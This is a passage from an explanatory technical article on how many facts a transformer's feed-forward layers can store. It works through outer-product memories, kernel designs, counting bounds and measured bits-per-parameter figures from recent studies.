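A feed-forward layer usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, but without a nonlinearity the extra neurons would add no capacity, because the two weight matrices would multiply out to a single d × d matrix with the same d² limit as before. The layer would also fail on the four athletes who share two first names and two surnames.

Garcia and colleagues add the mildest nonlinearity that works. They take the gated layer and drop the function σ, which leaves

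F(x) = B((Ax) ⊙ (Gx)).

Neuron r measures the input along two directions, aᵣ and gᵣ, and multiplies the two readings. With a convenient scaling, its activation is

φᵣ(x) = (aᵣ·x)(gᵣ·x)/√m.

We draw the directions aᵣ and gᵣ at random and never change them. All the information about the facts goes into the output weights. For neuron r, these are

bᵣ = φᵣ(k₁)u₁ + φᵣ(k₂)u₂ + … + φᵣ(k_N)u_N.

We run each key through the layer, multiply its correct value by neuron r's activation, and add the result to that neuron's output weights. This requires no training. The result is again an outer-product memory, with the pattern of m activations in place of the key.

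Suppose that, before scaling, Michael Jordan's key gives readings of 0.8 and −1.5 at some neuron. The activation is their product, −1.2, so we add −1.2 times the vector for his value to the neuron's output weights. When the same key arrives later, the activation is again −1.2, and the neuron's output includes (−1.2)² = 1.44 times that vector. This multiplier is a square, so it is positive at every neuron, and the contributions add up. If a different key gives an activation of 0.5, the neuron's output includes 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.6 times the vector for Michael Jordan's value. At another neuron the product may be positive. Across thousands of neurons, these unwanted contributions mostly cancel.

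Summing over neurons, the output of the layer is

F(x) = K(k₁, x)u₁ + K(k₂, x)u₂ + … + K(k_N, x)u_N,

where K(k, x) is the dot product of the two activation patterns. Researchers call such a measure of similarity a kernel. Garcia and colleagues show that with random directions, its average is exactly (k·x)², the square of the ordinary overlap. For a key compared with itself, that is 1. For two unrelated keys, it is about 1/d, smaller than the overlap of about 1/√d that the plain matrix had to live with.

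A layer with m neurons only approximates this average, and for unrelated keys the error is about 1/√m. With d = 1,000 and m = 4,000, the squared overlap is 0.001 on average and the error is about 0.016. Most of the noise therefore comes from the error, and adding neurons reduces it until m is around d², which is a million neurons in this case. Beyond that, most of the noise comes from the overlap of the keys themselves, and more neurons of this kind don't help.

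### Signal and cross-talk

The margin of fact i over the rival value uⱼ splits into two parts. The signal is the contribution of the fact itself:

K(kᵢ, kᵢ) × (uᵢ − uⱼ)·uᵢ.

The cross-talk is the contribution of all the others:

the sum over t ≠ i of K(kₜ, kᵢ) × (uᵢ − uⱼ)·uₜ.

Both factors of the signal are close to 1. In the cross-talk, K(kₜ, kᵢ) is typically about 1/√m, and the value factor is typically about √(2/d). Each of the other facts therefore adds an error of about √(2/(md)), with a random sign. Errors with random signs grow with the square root of their number, so N of them add up to about

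√(2N/(md)).

This expression shows how the layer can hold more facts than it has neurons, because the number of neurons appears only in the product md, which is the number of output weights. Cross-talk does harm only when the activation patterns overlap and the values overlap too. More neurons make the first overlap less likely, and more dimensions make the second less likely.

A fact survives only if it beats every rival, and there are about N² comparisons in all. For a bell curve, the worst of N² draws is about 2√(ln N) standard deviations out. Multiplying this by the typical cross-talk gives the form of the bound that Garcia and colleagues prove for isotropic keys and values:

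worst margin ≥ 1 − C√(N log N/(md)),

with high probability. The theorem leaves the constant C unspecified, and the bell-curve estimate puts it at about 2.8. The bound is positive when md is larger than C²N log N. Rearranged, the number of facts per neuron can be as large as d/(C² log N), so wider vectors allow each neuron to serve more facts. Garcia and colleagues built such layers with varying numbers of facts and neurons, and the predicted curve accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the worst margins they measured.

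Random input weights are close to the best choice for this kind of memory. A layer with m neurons turns each key into a pattern of m numbers, and N patterns cannot all be orthogonal in m dimensions once N exceeds m. By the same reasoning as the Welch bound, the squared overlaps between at least one key's pattern and all the others must add up to at least about N/m − 1. With 20,000 facts and 4,000 neurons, this minimum is 4, while random input weights give about 5. Garcia and colleagues use this argument to show that no activation patterns chosen without regard to the values can improve on the cross-talk term by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Designs that adapt the input weights to the facts can use fewer parameters.

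### Five facts per neuron, worked through

The following table applies the bell-curve estimate to a layer with d = 1,000 and m = 4,000. All keys and values are random, and every fact has its own value. The signal is close to 1 in every row.

| Facts | Facts per neuron | Typical cross-talk | Comparisons | Worst cross-talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.045 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 0.26 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 0.10 | 4 × 10⁸ | 0.63 |
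| 40,000 | 10 | 0.14 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 0.92 |
| 200,000 | 50 | 0.32 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.2 |

For 20,000 facts, the standard deviation of the cross-talk is √(2 × 20,000/(1,000 × 4,000)) = √0.01 = 0.1. The largest cross-talk across 400 million comparisons is about 6.3 standard deviations, or 0.63. The signal is larger than this, so the layer stores all 20,000 facts, or five per neuron.

The signal also varies, because it is an average of the squares of m activations. Each square has mean 1 and variance 8 before scaling, so the signal has variance 8/m = 0.002. The overlap between the right value and the rival adds 1/d = 0.001, and the rival's own fact adds 1/m = 0.00025. Adding the 0.01 from cross-talk brings the total variance to about 0.013 and the standard deviation to 0.115. The worst case is now about 0.72, and the margin of 0.28 leaves some room for the slightly noisy keys that attention delivers.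 With 40,000 facts, the same correction uses up nearly all the remaining margin, so this design reaches its limit at about ten facts per neuron.

With 200,000 facts, the correct value still scores about 1 on average. But the highest score among the wrong values is typically also about 1, so the layer gets roughly half of its facts wrong.

The theorem does not guarantee these estimates. One of its conditions is that m must be at least L³, where L is the logarithm of (a constant times N², divided by the allowed chance of failure). Even if we ignore the constant and the chance of failure, 20,000 facts would require nearly 8,000 neurons. The estimates also assume that the cross-talk still follows a bell curve 6 standard deviations from its average, which is plausible for a sum of 20,000 small terms.

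The layer holds five facts per neuron, but it has four million output weights, or 200 for every fact. Each fact is a choice among 20,000 values and takes 14.3 bits, so the 20,000 facts take about 286,000 bits. That is 0.07 bits per output weight, a small fraction of what a weight can store.

Capacity grows quickly with layer size. By the same estimate, a gated layer with the dimensions of one of GPT-3's feed-forward layers (d = 12,288 and m = 49,152) would hold nearly five million random facts, or about 100 per neuron.

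### What the estimate leaves out

Real keys are not spread evenly over the sphere. For example, if a key is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, rescaled to length 1, then the keys for Michael Jordan and Michael Smith have an overlap of one half. The kernel squares this to 0.25, while its value for unrelated names is about 0.016. If the memory holds 100 other people named Michael, they add 100 × 0.25² × 2/1,000 = 0.0125 to the variance of the cross-talk for Michael Jordan, more than the 0.01 added by the 20,000 facts about people with unrelated names. Earlier layers could reduce this noise by turning names into less similar keys before the lookup.

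Facts that share an answer are a bigger problem. Garcia and colleagues define capacity in terms of every possible set of facts, but their theorem for isotropic embeddings gives each key an independent random value, so the value factor in the cross-talk is small, about √(2/d). If the 20,000 values are replaced with three sports, each played by a third of the athletes, many of the cross-talk terms lose that small factor. When we compare basketball with baseball for Michael Jordan, every other basketball player adds K(kₜ, kᵢ) to the margin at full strength, and every baseball player subtracts it. These roughly 13,300 terms, each about 0.016 in size, together produce noise of about 1.8 against a signal of 1. The design that stored 20,000 facts with distinct answers therefore fails on the article's standard example of athletes and their sports, even though the sports take far fewer bits to store.

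Nichani and colleagues' theorem for a transformer with a feed-forward layer has a condition of this kind. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it requires at least as many neurons as there are facts that share the most common answer.

Better output weights can increase the number of stored facts only to a limit. With the input weights fixed, the choice between two sports depends on one weighted sum of the m activations. As with the plain matrix, such a sum can separate random keys into two arbitrary groups only if there are at most about 2m keys, twice the number of weights. To store more than about two such facts per neuron, a layer has to hold information in its input weights too. Training seems able to put information there. When Nichani and colleagues trained both matrices of a layer on keys that shared just 32 answers, the number of keys it could store still grew in proportion to md.

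### Every layer as a memory of its examples

The design above is only one way to set the weights, and a trained layer's weights will be different. But Garcia and colleagues prove that we can rewrite any feed-forward layer as a Hebbian memory of its own outputs, after a correction called whitening.

Write the layer as F(x) = Bφ(x), where φ(x) is the pattern of activations, whatever nonlinearity produces it. Choose N example inputs x₁, …, x_N and record the layer's outputs, yᵢ = F(xᵢ). Then compute the m × m matrix

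S = (1/N) × the sum over i of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ,

which records how strongly each pair of neurons tends to be active together. Garcia and colleagues call S the empirical feature covariance. If S has an inverse, then for every input x, including those outside the examples,

F(x) = (1/N) × the sum over i of yᵢ × φ(xᵢ)ᵀS⁻¹φ(x).

This has the same form as the memory we built by hand. Each recorded output is weighted by how similar its input is to the query. The only addition is S⁻¹, which does the whitening. If two neurons nearly always fire together, a plain dot product counts the same evidence twice, and S⁻¹ corrects for this.

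The proof uses yᵢ = Bφ(xᵢ), which makes the average of yᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀ over the N inputs equal to BS. Multiplying on the right by S⁻¹ gives B, and Bφ(x) is the original layer.

The matrix S has an inverse only if the activation patterns of the examples span all m dimensions. This requires at least as many examples as neurons, and no neuron's activations can be zero on every example or a linear combination of the other neurons' activations. Ordinary text supplies more than enough examples for a layer with 49,152 neurons, but a single dead neuron would leave S without an inverse. Removing that neuron would not change the outputs on those examples.

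The theorem is exact, but despite the slogan "MLPs are Hebbians", it doesn't show that a trained layer learned its facts by adding up outer products, or even that it learned any facts. The formula reproduces the layer equally well from any inputs whose activation patterns span the space, including meaningless random vectors. The recorded yᵢ are whatever the layer outputs for those inputs, right or wrong.

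It lets us apply the analysis of signal and cross-talk to any layer. If the examples are the keys of known facts, the margins depend on the whitened similarity between keys and the overlap between outputs and values, both of which we can compute. From this point of view, training the input weights means choosing a kernel. Whitening also improves the hand-built memory. In the example with 20,000 facts and 4,000 neurons, it lowers the average sum of squared overlaps, relative to the signal, from about 5 to the minimum of 4.

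### What a single neuron looks like

In the layer with 20,000 facts, each of the 4,000 neurons has two random directions as its input weights. These directions don't match any particular name, and they would be the same if the layer stored entirely different facts. Each neuron responds to almost every key, positively to about half of them and negatively to the rest. The keys that activate it most have nothing in common except that they happen to align with its two directions.

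The neuron's output weights are a mixture of all 20,000 values, and a typical value makes up about 0.7% of the mixture's length. Listing the values that score highest with these weights would be an unreliable way to read the neuron. A stored value typically contributes about 0.016 to its own score, while the other values contribute random noise of about 0.07, so the top of the list would mostly depend on which vectors lined up by chance.

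A single neuron carries very little information about each fact. When we look up a fact and compare the right answer with a given wrong one, the neuron contributes a signal of 1/4,000 on average, with noise about six times as large. Its contribution points to the right answer only about 54% of the time. Adding up 4,000 neurons multiplies the signal by 4,000 but the noise by only about 63, the square root of 4,000, so the total signal is 1 and the noise is 0.1.

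Anyone who knows the key can still change a fact easily, by adding one term to each neuron's output weights, as in the edits by Meng and colleagues. The term is the new value minus the old one, multiplied by the neuron's activation for the key. This changes all 4,000 neurons, each by about 1% of the length of its output weights.

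## What is the most a layer can store, and which designs come close?

A layer with 4,000 neurons can store 20,000 random facts by adding them together in its output weights, and the limit of this method is about 40,000. Other ways of setting the weights store more, but a simple counting argument sets an upper limit for all of them.

### Counting the possible fact sets

If each of N keys can go with any of M values, there are M^N possible sets of facts, because the choices for each key multiply. With three athletes and three sports, there are 3^3 = 27.

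Now fix the key and value vectors and consider one setting of the weights. It produces one output for each key, and at most one value can score highest against that output. One setting of the weights therefore stores at most one fact set. A layer with W weights of b bits each has 2^(bW) settings. To be capable of storing any fact set, it needs at least as many settings as there are fact sets:

2^(bW) ≥ M^N, or W ≥ N log₂M / b.

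This argument gives the N log M minimum from the first section. It does not depend on neurons, layers or training, so it covers a whole transformer as well as a single layer. If every fact must have its own value, there are N! fact sets instead of N^N, which lowers the minimum by only about 1.4 bits per fact.

A neuron in a gated layer of width d has 3d weights, so the bound allows up to 3db/log₂M facts per neuron. With d = 1,000 and M = 20,000, that is about 210 facts per neuron for every bit a weight can hold. At any width, the bound allows up to b/log₂M facts per weight, which for the same M is about one fact for every 14 one-bit weights.

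The hand-built layer stores far less than this limit. Its 4,000 neurons have 12 million weights, and its 20,000 facts take 286,000 bits, or about 0.02 bits per weight. Two thirds of the weights are random input directions that hold no facts. If every weight held one usable bit, the layer could store about 840,000 facts with 20,000 possible answers each.

### Imitating a kernel of higher degree

The hand-built layer compares keys by the square of their overlap. An earlier design by Nichani and colleagues can use higher powers, and it works in an ordinary layer without gates, Vᵀσ(Wx). They prove that such a layer can store N facts with random keys and values once md exceeds N times some power of log N.

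The design relies on Hermite polynomials, which begin h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 and h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6. If a and b are vectors of length 1 and w is a random direction with coordinates drawn from a bell curve, the product h_q(w·a)h_q(w·b) averages to (a·b)^q over w, while the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero.

As before, the input weights are random. To write the facts, we run each key through h_q and add the results up in the output weights of neuron i:

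vᵢ = (1/m) × the sum over all facts t of h_q(wᵢ·kₜ)uₜ.

To read a fact, the layer applies its usual nonlinearity σ. We can write σ as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, and on average only the part of degree q responds to what we wrote. Up to a constant factor, the output is close to

(k₁·x)^q u₁ + (k₂·x)^q u₂ + … + (k_N·x)^q u_N.

A higher power suppresses unwanted facts more strongly, but it stops helping once the unwanted overlap falls below the error of about 1/√m that comes from having only m neurons. Nichani and colleagues therefore choose q close to log m/log d. With d = 1,000 and m = 4,000, this ratio is 1.2. The ratio is always between 1 and 2 in transformers whose feed-forward layers are four times as wide as the residual stream, so the quadratic kernel is enough for them.

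The full proof replaces these features with the neural tangent kernel, a linear approximation of how a network responds to small changes in its weights. The resulting guarantee is very loose. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* puts the required number of parameters at N log¹²M, which is the counting bound multiplied by log¹¹M. For 20,000 values, that factor is about 90 billion, using the natural logarithm. The measurements below show that real layers of this kind need nowhere near that many extra parameters, so most of the factor comes from the method of proof.

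### Solving for a compressed answer

Both of these designs tolerate cross-talk and rely on it cancelling out. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* describes a layer that removes cross-talk by solving equations. The first part, the encoder, gives each key a short list of exactly chosen numbers. The second part, the decoder, expands the list into a vector that favours the right value.

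The encoder is easiest to follow with "two-hot" keys, which have a single 1, a single −1 and zeros everywhere else. In three dimensions there are six of them, including (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). Suppose that the encoder should return 0.7 for the first and −0.4 for the second. It computes

the sum of the entries of ReLU(x) ⊙ (Ax).

For both keys, ReLU(x) is (1, 0, 0), so only the first neuron contributes. We set its row of A to (0, −0.7, 0.4). The dot product of this row with (1, −1, 0) is 0.7, and with (1, 0, −1) it is −0.4, as required. The second neuron handles the two keys with a 1 in the second place, and the third handles the remaining two.

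In d dimensions, a layer of d neurons returns d(d − 1) arbitrary numbers without error. Each neuron serves d − 1 keys, and each key has its own weight. The layer therefore stores more items than it has neurons and is still readable.

For general keys, the gate directions G are random and the encoder's output is

σ(g₁·x)(a₁·x) + σ(g₂·x)(a₂·x) + … .

Once G is fixed, this is linear in the entries of A. Each of the N keys gives one equation, and each neuron supplies d unknowns. As long as the keys have no special alignment, the equations have a solution whenever there are at least N/d neurons. For 20,000 keys in 1,000 dimensions, 20 neurons are enough to store one exact number per key. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) traces a similar count to Baum, who showed in 1988 that N/d on/off neurons can memorise N labels.

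Reproducing a whole value vector this way would take d numbers per key, which is too many, but the right value only has to score higher than the others. The decoder therefore starts with a random d × c matrix D, with c much smaller than d. The encoder's target for a value u is the compressed vector Dᵀu, and the layer's output is D times that. The score of another value uⱼ is (Dᵀuⱼ)·(Dᵀu), the dot product of their compressed vectors. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma says that a random projection roughly preserves the geometry of a set of points if c is large enough, and that c only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of points. (Values that cluster together need a larger c.) The decoder merges with the encoder's output weights, so the result is still an ordinary gated layer.

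For random values, the chance that a given rival beats the right value after compression is at most about 2^(−c/2). With 20,000 values there are 400 million comparisons, so c = 60 should be enough. Sixty numbers at 20 neurons each take 1,200 neurons, or about 17 facts per neuron. A usable layer would need more neurons than this minimum, because the solution is very sensitive to errors in the key when there are only just enough unknowns.

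The advantage is much larger when facts share answers. Adding up outer products failed to store which of three sports each of 20,000 athletes plays, even with 4,000 neurons. The encoder needs only two numbers per athlete, because two numbers can place the three sports at the corners of a triangle. By the same count, this takes 40 neurons, or 500 athletes per neuron. The encoder needs fewer neurons because it stores the facts in the input weights A, whereas the hand-built layer left its input weights random.

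### How the designs compare with training

The table gives each design's cost up to constant factors. Dividing by d gives the number of neurons.

| Design | Parameters | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting bound, at a fixed number of bits per weight | N log M | any | any |
| Exact value vectors, no compression | dN | no special alignment | any set in which each value can win |
| Hermite features (Nichani and colleagues) | N log¹²M | random | random, as many as keys |
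| Quadratic kernel (Garcia and colleagues) | N log N | random | random, one for each fact |
| Encoder and decoder | N log M | no special alignment | well spread; clustered values cost more |

The last two designs grow at the same rate as the counting bound, and their creators call them information-theoretically optimal. That description applies to the number of parameters. When Garcia and colleagues limit the precision of each parameter, their design uses a factor of log N more bits in total than the bound requires. The encoder–decoder design matches the bound in bits when both keys and values are two-hot.

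Two overlapping groups of researchers, mostly at Stanford, measured the constant factors. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, from December 2025, reports that the encoder–decoder layer needs 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the design by Nichani and colleagues. An ordinary layer trained by gradient descent needs about 20 times fewer than the encoder–decoder layer. Training only the encoder let the layer store about three times as many facts, and training only the decoder about four times as many. Training both reduced the gap to the ordinary layer to a factor of about 4.

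In July 2026, Garcia and colleagues published separate measurements for their own designs. They searched for the smallest layer that recalled every fact, using widths (d) of 64, 90 and 128 and up to d² facts, or 16,384 at the largest width. Their best version fits its input weights to the facts by least squares instead of drawing them at random. It needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the design by Nichani and colleagues, but still 6 to 10 times more than a trained layer. Inside a one-layer transformer, it needed at most 3 times more.

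These ranges are for different designs, so they don't show which group's layer is better. Garcia and colleagues' figures also don't measure the high-degree kernel, because their comparison layer used Hermite features of degree 1.

How the required layer size grows is more informative. The December paper varied the number of facts separately from the width. The Hermite design needed a disproportionately large layer when many facts had to fit into few dimensions, while the encoder–decoder layer and the trained layer followed the same trend at every width. This makes the encoder–decoder layer a possible model of what training produces, but the evidence is weak because any nearly optimal layer has to grow roughly like N log M, whatever mechanism it uses.

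### The best possible matrix

For a plain d × d matrix, the limit of N ln N/d² = 1/2 is exact when d is large. A matrix that stores all N random facts exists below this limit but not above it. Two groups arrived at this threshold independently in May 2026. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* derived it with methods from statistical physics, for a simplified problem in which each key has its own fresh set of competing values. The first version of *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* conjectured it for the original problem, and a revised version proved it.

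The factor of one half comes from the highest-scoring wrong value. Suppose the right value scores 1 and the wrong values have random scores with a standard deviation of √N/d. The largest of N such scores is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero, so it reaches 1 when √(2N ln N)/d = 1, or N ln N = d²/2.

A sum of outer products works only up to N ln N/d² = 1/8, because the right value's score fluctuates as well as the wrong values' scores. For the worst of the N keys, the right value scores √(2 ln N) standard deviations too low, and the highest-scoring wrong value is too high by the same amount. The noise therefore has to be half as large as it could be if only the wrong values' scores fluctuated, so N ln N has to be four times smaller.

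The best matrix removes the fluctuation in the correct scores. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* reports that when matrices were trained with d = 150, the wrong scores still followed a bell curve, as they do in a sum of outer products. The correct scores, which scatter widely in such a sum, bunched just above the highest wrong scores.

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* builds a matrix that works in a similar way. It stores all the facts as a sum of outer products in most of the coordinates and reserves a small share of them. It then finds the few keys whose margins are too small and stores their facts again in the reserved coordinates, each with a strength that matches its shortfall. These facts hardly interfere with one another because there are so few of them. To show that no matrix can do better, the paper finds positive multiples of the N² requirements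 that add up to zero for every matrix. Meeting every requirement would make that sum positive, so no matrix can meet them all.

At the threshold, the facts take N log₂N = 0.72d² bits, or 0.72 bits per weight, compared with 0.18 for a sum of outer products. Matrices of realistic size store somewhat more per weight, because capacity approaches this limit very slowly as d grows. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* conjectures a correction, d² = N(2 ln N − 3 ln ln N), that fits its simulations well. At d = 1,000, the correction raises the predicted maximum from about 46,000 facts to about 67,000.

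The full matrix can be replaced with a pair of narrower matrices, which is equivalent to a feed-forward layer without a nonlinearity. With d/2 hidden units, the pair has as many weights as the full matrix, and the threshold falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. With d/4 hidden units, it has half as many weights, and the threshold is 0.31. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* proves that such matrices exist up to these thresholds, but its proof that none can exceed them covers only the simplified problem.

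### Accepting a shortlist

The factor ln N arises because the right value must beat every rival. If later layers can choose among several candidates, the memory only has to put the right value near the top. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* analyses a rule under which the right value must score higher than the average score of the top fraction r of its rivals. A value that passes this test must also be in the top fraction r.

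Under this rule, the number of facts grows in proportion to d², without the logarithm. Let κ be the average of the top fraction r of a standard bell curve, φ the height of that curve and Φ the share of it below a given point. The critical number of facts is

N = d²/[(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)].

The memory can hold up to this many facts and still pass the test for all but a vanishing fraction of keys. The formula gives about 0.25d² facts for a shortlist of the top 10% and about 0.12d² for the top 1%. At d = 1,000, that is 246,000 and 123,000 facts, several times more than the matrix can recall outright.

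Each of these facts also carries less information. Narrowing the answer down to the top 10% takes 3.3 bits, and narrowing it to the top 1% takes 6.6. Multiplying by the number of facts per weight gives about 0.82 bits per weight in both cases, close to the 0.72 for exact recall. The looser rule lets the matrix store many more facts, but only slightly more information in total.

### A million facts in a thousand parameters

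Some theorems appear to break the counting bound. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that a transformer can memorise labels for N input sequences with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million sequences, this is about a thousand parameters.

The explanation is that a single parameter can store many answers if it has enough precision. Suppose the answers to four yes/no questions are 1, 0, 1 and 1. We can store them all in one parameter as the binary fraction 0.1011. To read the third answer, we double the number and drop the whole part, which leaves 0.011, then do the same again, which leaves 0.11. The first digit after the point is now the third answer. A network can carry out these steps with ReLUs, but it needs depth, and the construction by Kajitsuka and Sato has about √N layers.

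The counting bound therefore still holds. To give each of a million sequences a yes/no label, a thousand weights would need about a thousand bits each. At 16 bits per weight, the same task takes at least 62,500 weights.

Memorising N points takes at least about √N parameters, even with unlimited precision, because a feed-forward ReLU network with W parameters can give arbitrary yes/no labels to at most about W² points. Kajitsuka and Sato cite an earlier theorem for this limit. Their own construction assumes that different token vectors are a minimum distance apart. Without such an assumption, memorising N arbitrary points takes at least (N − 1)/2 parameters.

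These networks are unlikely to resemble trained language models. Nichani and colleagues call such constructions unwieldy and note that they cannot be learned at limited precision, but a rounded version of their own outer-product matrix still works when the number of bits per weight grows no faster than a power of log N.

### Fifty thousand facts in nineteen dimensions

A result from October 2026 looks even harder to reconcile with the bound. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, trained small one-layer transformers on random facts, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. For each set of facts, they searched for the smallest width at which the model recalled everything. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts:

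d ≈ 2.76 ln(N + 81) − 10.1.

The number of facts grew exponentially with the width. The largest set had 49,920 facts and needed a width of 19. At that width, the feed-forward layer has 76 neurons, so there were more than 650 facts per neuron.

These facts take about 700,000 bits, but the attention and feed-forward layers had only 4,617 parameters between them. Each parameter would have to store about 152 bits to hold them all, far more than the usual 16 or 32. Most of the information must therefore have been in the embedding table, which had a trained vector for every subject, relation and object. It had 316,000 parameters, 99% of the total, and grew in proportion to the number of facts.

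The next table shows how the parameters were divided in several of the experiments. The bits per parameter in the last three rows are calculated from the sizes that Basareh and colleagues report.

| Entities | Relations | Layers | Facts | Width | Parameters in the embedding table | Other parameters | Bits per parameter, all counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 45 | 3.3 | 60 | 183 | 0.72 |
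| 16,640 | 3 | 1 | 49,920 | 19 | 316,217 | 4,617 | 2.18 |
| 9,216 | 1 | 1 | 9,216 | 6 | 55,302 | 522 | 2.17 |
| 96 | 96 | 1 | 9,216 | 45 | 8,640 | 24,975 | 1.81 |
| about 1,600 | 3 | 16 | 4,850 | 8 | about 13,000 | 13,968 | 1.92 |

The third and fourth rows have the same number of facts. With 9,216 entities, the embedding table is large and 522 other parameters are enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the embedding table is much smaller, so the rest of the network has to be almost fifty times larger. Yet the bits per parameter fall only from about 2.2 to 1.8. The bound holds in every row, and the exponential growth disappears once we count the parameters in the embedding table.

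Basareh and colleagues also show how much measured capacity depends on training. They tuned six training settings, trained on every fact at each step and allowed up to 40,000 steps. When they instead tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters outside the table had to grow roughly as N^1.5. A model that fails to learn a set of facts may therefore still have room for them.

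The number of facts a layer can store also depends on what counts as a fact. In one dataset, every relation was symmetric, so "A is a sibling of B" came with "B is a sibling of A". Each pair counted as two facts, although either one implied the other. In another dataset, one of the three relations followed from the other two, like "grandmother" from "mother" and "parent". With 360 or more facts, the models stored both datasets in fewer dimensions than unrelated facts, because there was less information to store.

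Basareh and colleagues gave every entity its own token, so each new entity added new parameters. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, and its embedding table has no row for "Michael Jordan". It therefore has to store most of the facts specific to Michael Jordan in its layers.

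## Do trained models store facts this densely?

Small language models trained on made-up biographies store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. That is more than 80 times as much per parameter as the hand-built layer with 20,000 facts. Models trained on random strings store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Both figures come from artificial data because experimenters can't know exactly how much there is to learn in natural data.

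### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people. Each had a name from a pool of 160 million, plus a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, all chosen at random. Excluding the name, one person's attributes take 47.6 bits, including 16 for the birth date. A program then wrote biographies using 50 sentence templates per attribute, so a model saw the same facts many times but hardly ever in the same words.

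Allen-Zhu and Li used the probabilities a model gave to the correct answers to measure how much it had learned. There are 200 possible birth cities, so identifying one takes 7.6 bits. If the model gives the right city a probability of one half, 1 bit of uncertainty is left and the model has learned the other 6.6. The total is the sum of these amounts over all attributes and people, plus a similar term for the names. It doesn't include how well the model predicts the wording of the sentences.

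The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. Splitting each feed-forward layer into 32 "experts", only one or two of which process a given token, lowered storage per parameter by a factor of just 1.3, so capacity depends mainly on the total number of parameters rather than the number in use at once.

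The models could also use the facts they had stored. After fine-tuning on questions and answers about half of the people, they answered questions about the other half. Accuracy dropped noticeably only in models that were nearly full.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) later used the same design in *Linger and Lose* and measured slightly lower figures, 1.72 bits per parameter in a model with 27 million parameters and about 1.6 in one with 47 million. The second figure leaves out one of three training runs, which broke down partway through.

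### Why random strings give a higher figure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. They trained each model on datasets of different sizes and took the largest amount it memorised as its capacity. The largest model they tabulated, with 6.86 million parameters, memorised 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. That is 3.66 bits per parameter, close to the paper's headline figure of 3.6. The average over 16 model shapes was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the number of bits in each weight raised capacity by only 9%.

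Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the 2-bit figure from the models' predictions, and used quantisation, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits, only as a later test. Morris and colleagues mistakenly describe the figure as an estimate obtained through quantisation.

Differences in the data and the amount of training could plausibly explain the gap. A model trained on biographies, unlike one trained on random strings, has to learn sentence patterns and which tokens make up a name, and none of that counts towards its 2 bits. Training also repeated each random string about 57,000 times (a million steps of 2,048 strings each, from a dataset of 36,000), compared with 1,000 times for each biography.

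Longer training can't fully explain the gap, though. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and still measured only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for sets of 1,560 facts or more. But they accepted a model only if it recalled every fact, whereas Morris and colleagues also counted partial memories of datasets too large to learn completely. None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

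Other measurements from 2026 show that the constant depends on the set-up. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers to attach random labels to four-token sequences and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) covers LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. An adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. This is a lower bound on its capacity, since the largest dataset gave the highest reading.

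| Study | What the model stored | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | biographies | 1,000 exposures | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | biographies | 100 exposures | about 1 |
| Paudel and Sheshappanavar | biographies | 1,000 exposures | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Basareh and colleagues | complete sets of random facts | up to 40,000 exposures | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Morris and colleagues | random strings | 1 million steps | 3.5 to 3.8 |
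| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | random strings, in an adapter | up to 16,000 steps | at least 2.0 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | varied | 0.79 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's parameter count from its factual knowledge, using a figure of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The spread in the table suggests that such estimates could easily be off by a factor of two, even before accounting for how often each fact appeared in the training text.

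### From bits to facts per neuron

One of Allen-Zhu and Li's models, with 16 layers and a width of 512, learned facts about two million people. Those facts, including the people's names, amount to about 108 million bits. The model had about 52 million parameters, so perfect recall would require storing 2.07 bits per parameter, which is about the measured limit.

This model had 32,768 neurons. If it stored nearly everything, as the measured ratio implies, it held the attributes of about 61 people per neuron, or more than 360 attributes. Some of that information must be in the attention weights, which make up about a third of each layer. If every weight holds an equal share, the feed-forward layers store about 240 attributes per neuron. Trained models can therefore hold far more facts than they have neurons, at least when the training data consists almost entirely of facts.

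Larger models have more weights per neuron. At 2 bits per weight, a GPT-3 neuron would have room for about 3,100 facts, double the earlier estimate, which assumed 1 bit per weight. But GPT-3 also had to learn grammar, style and much else, and many facts in its training text were rare. Nobody knows what share of its capacity went to facts.

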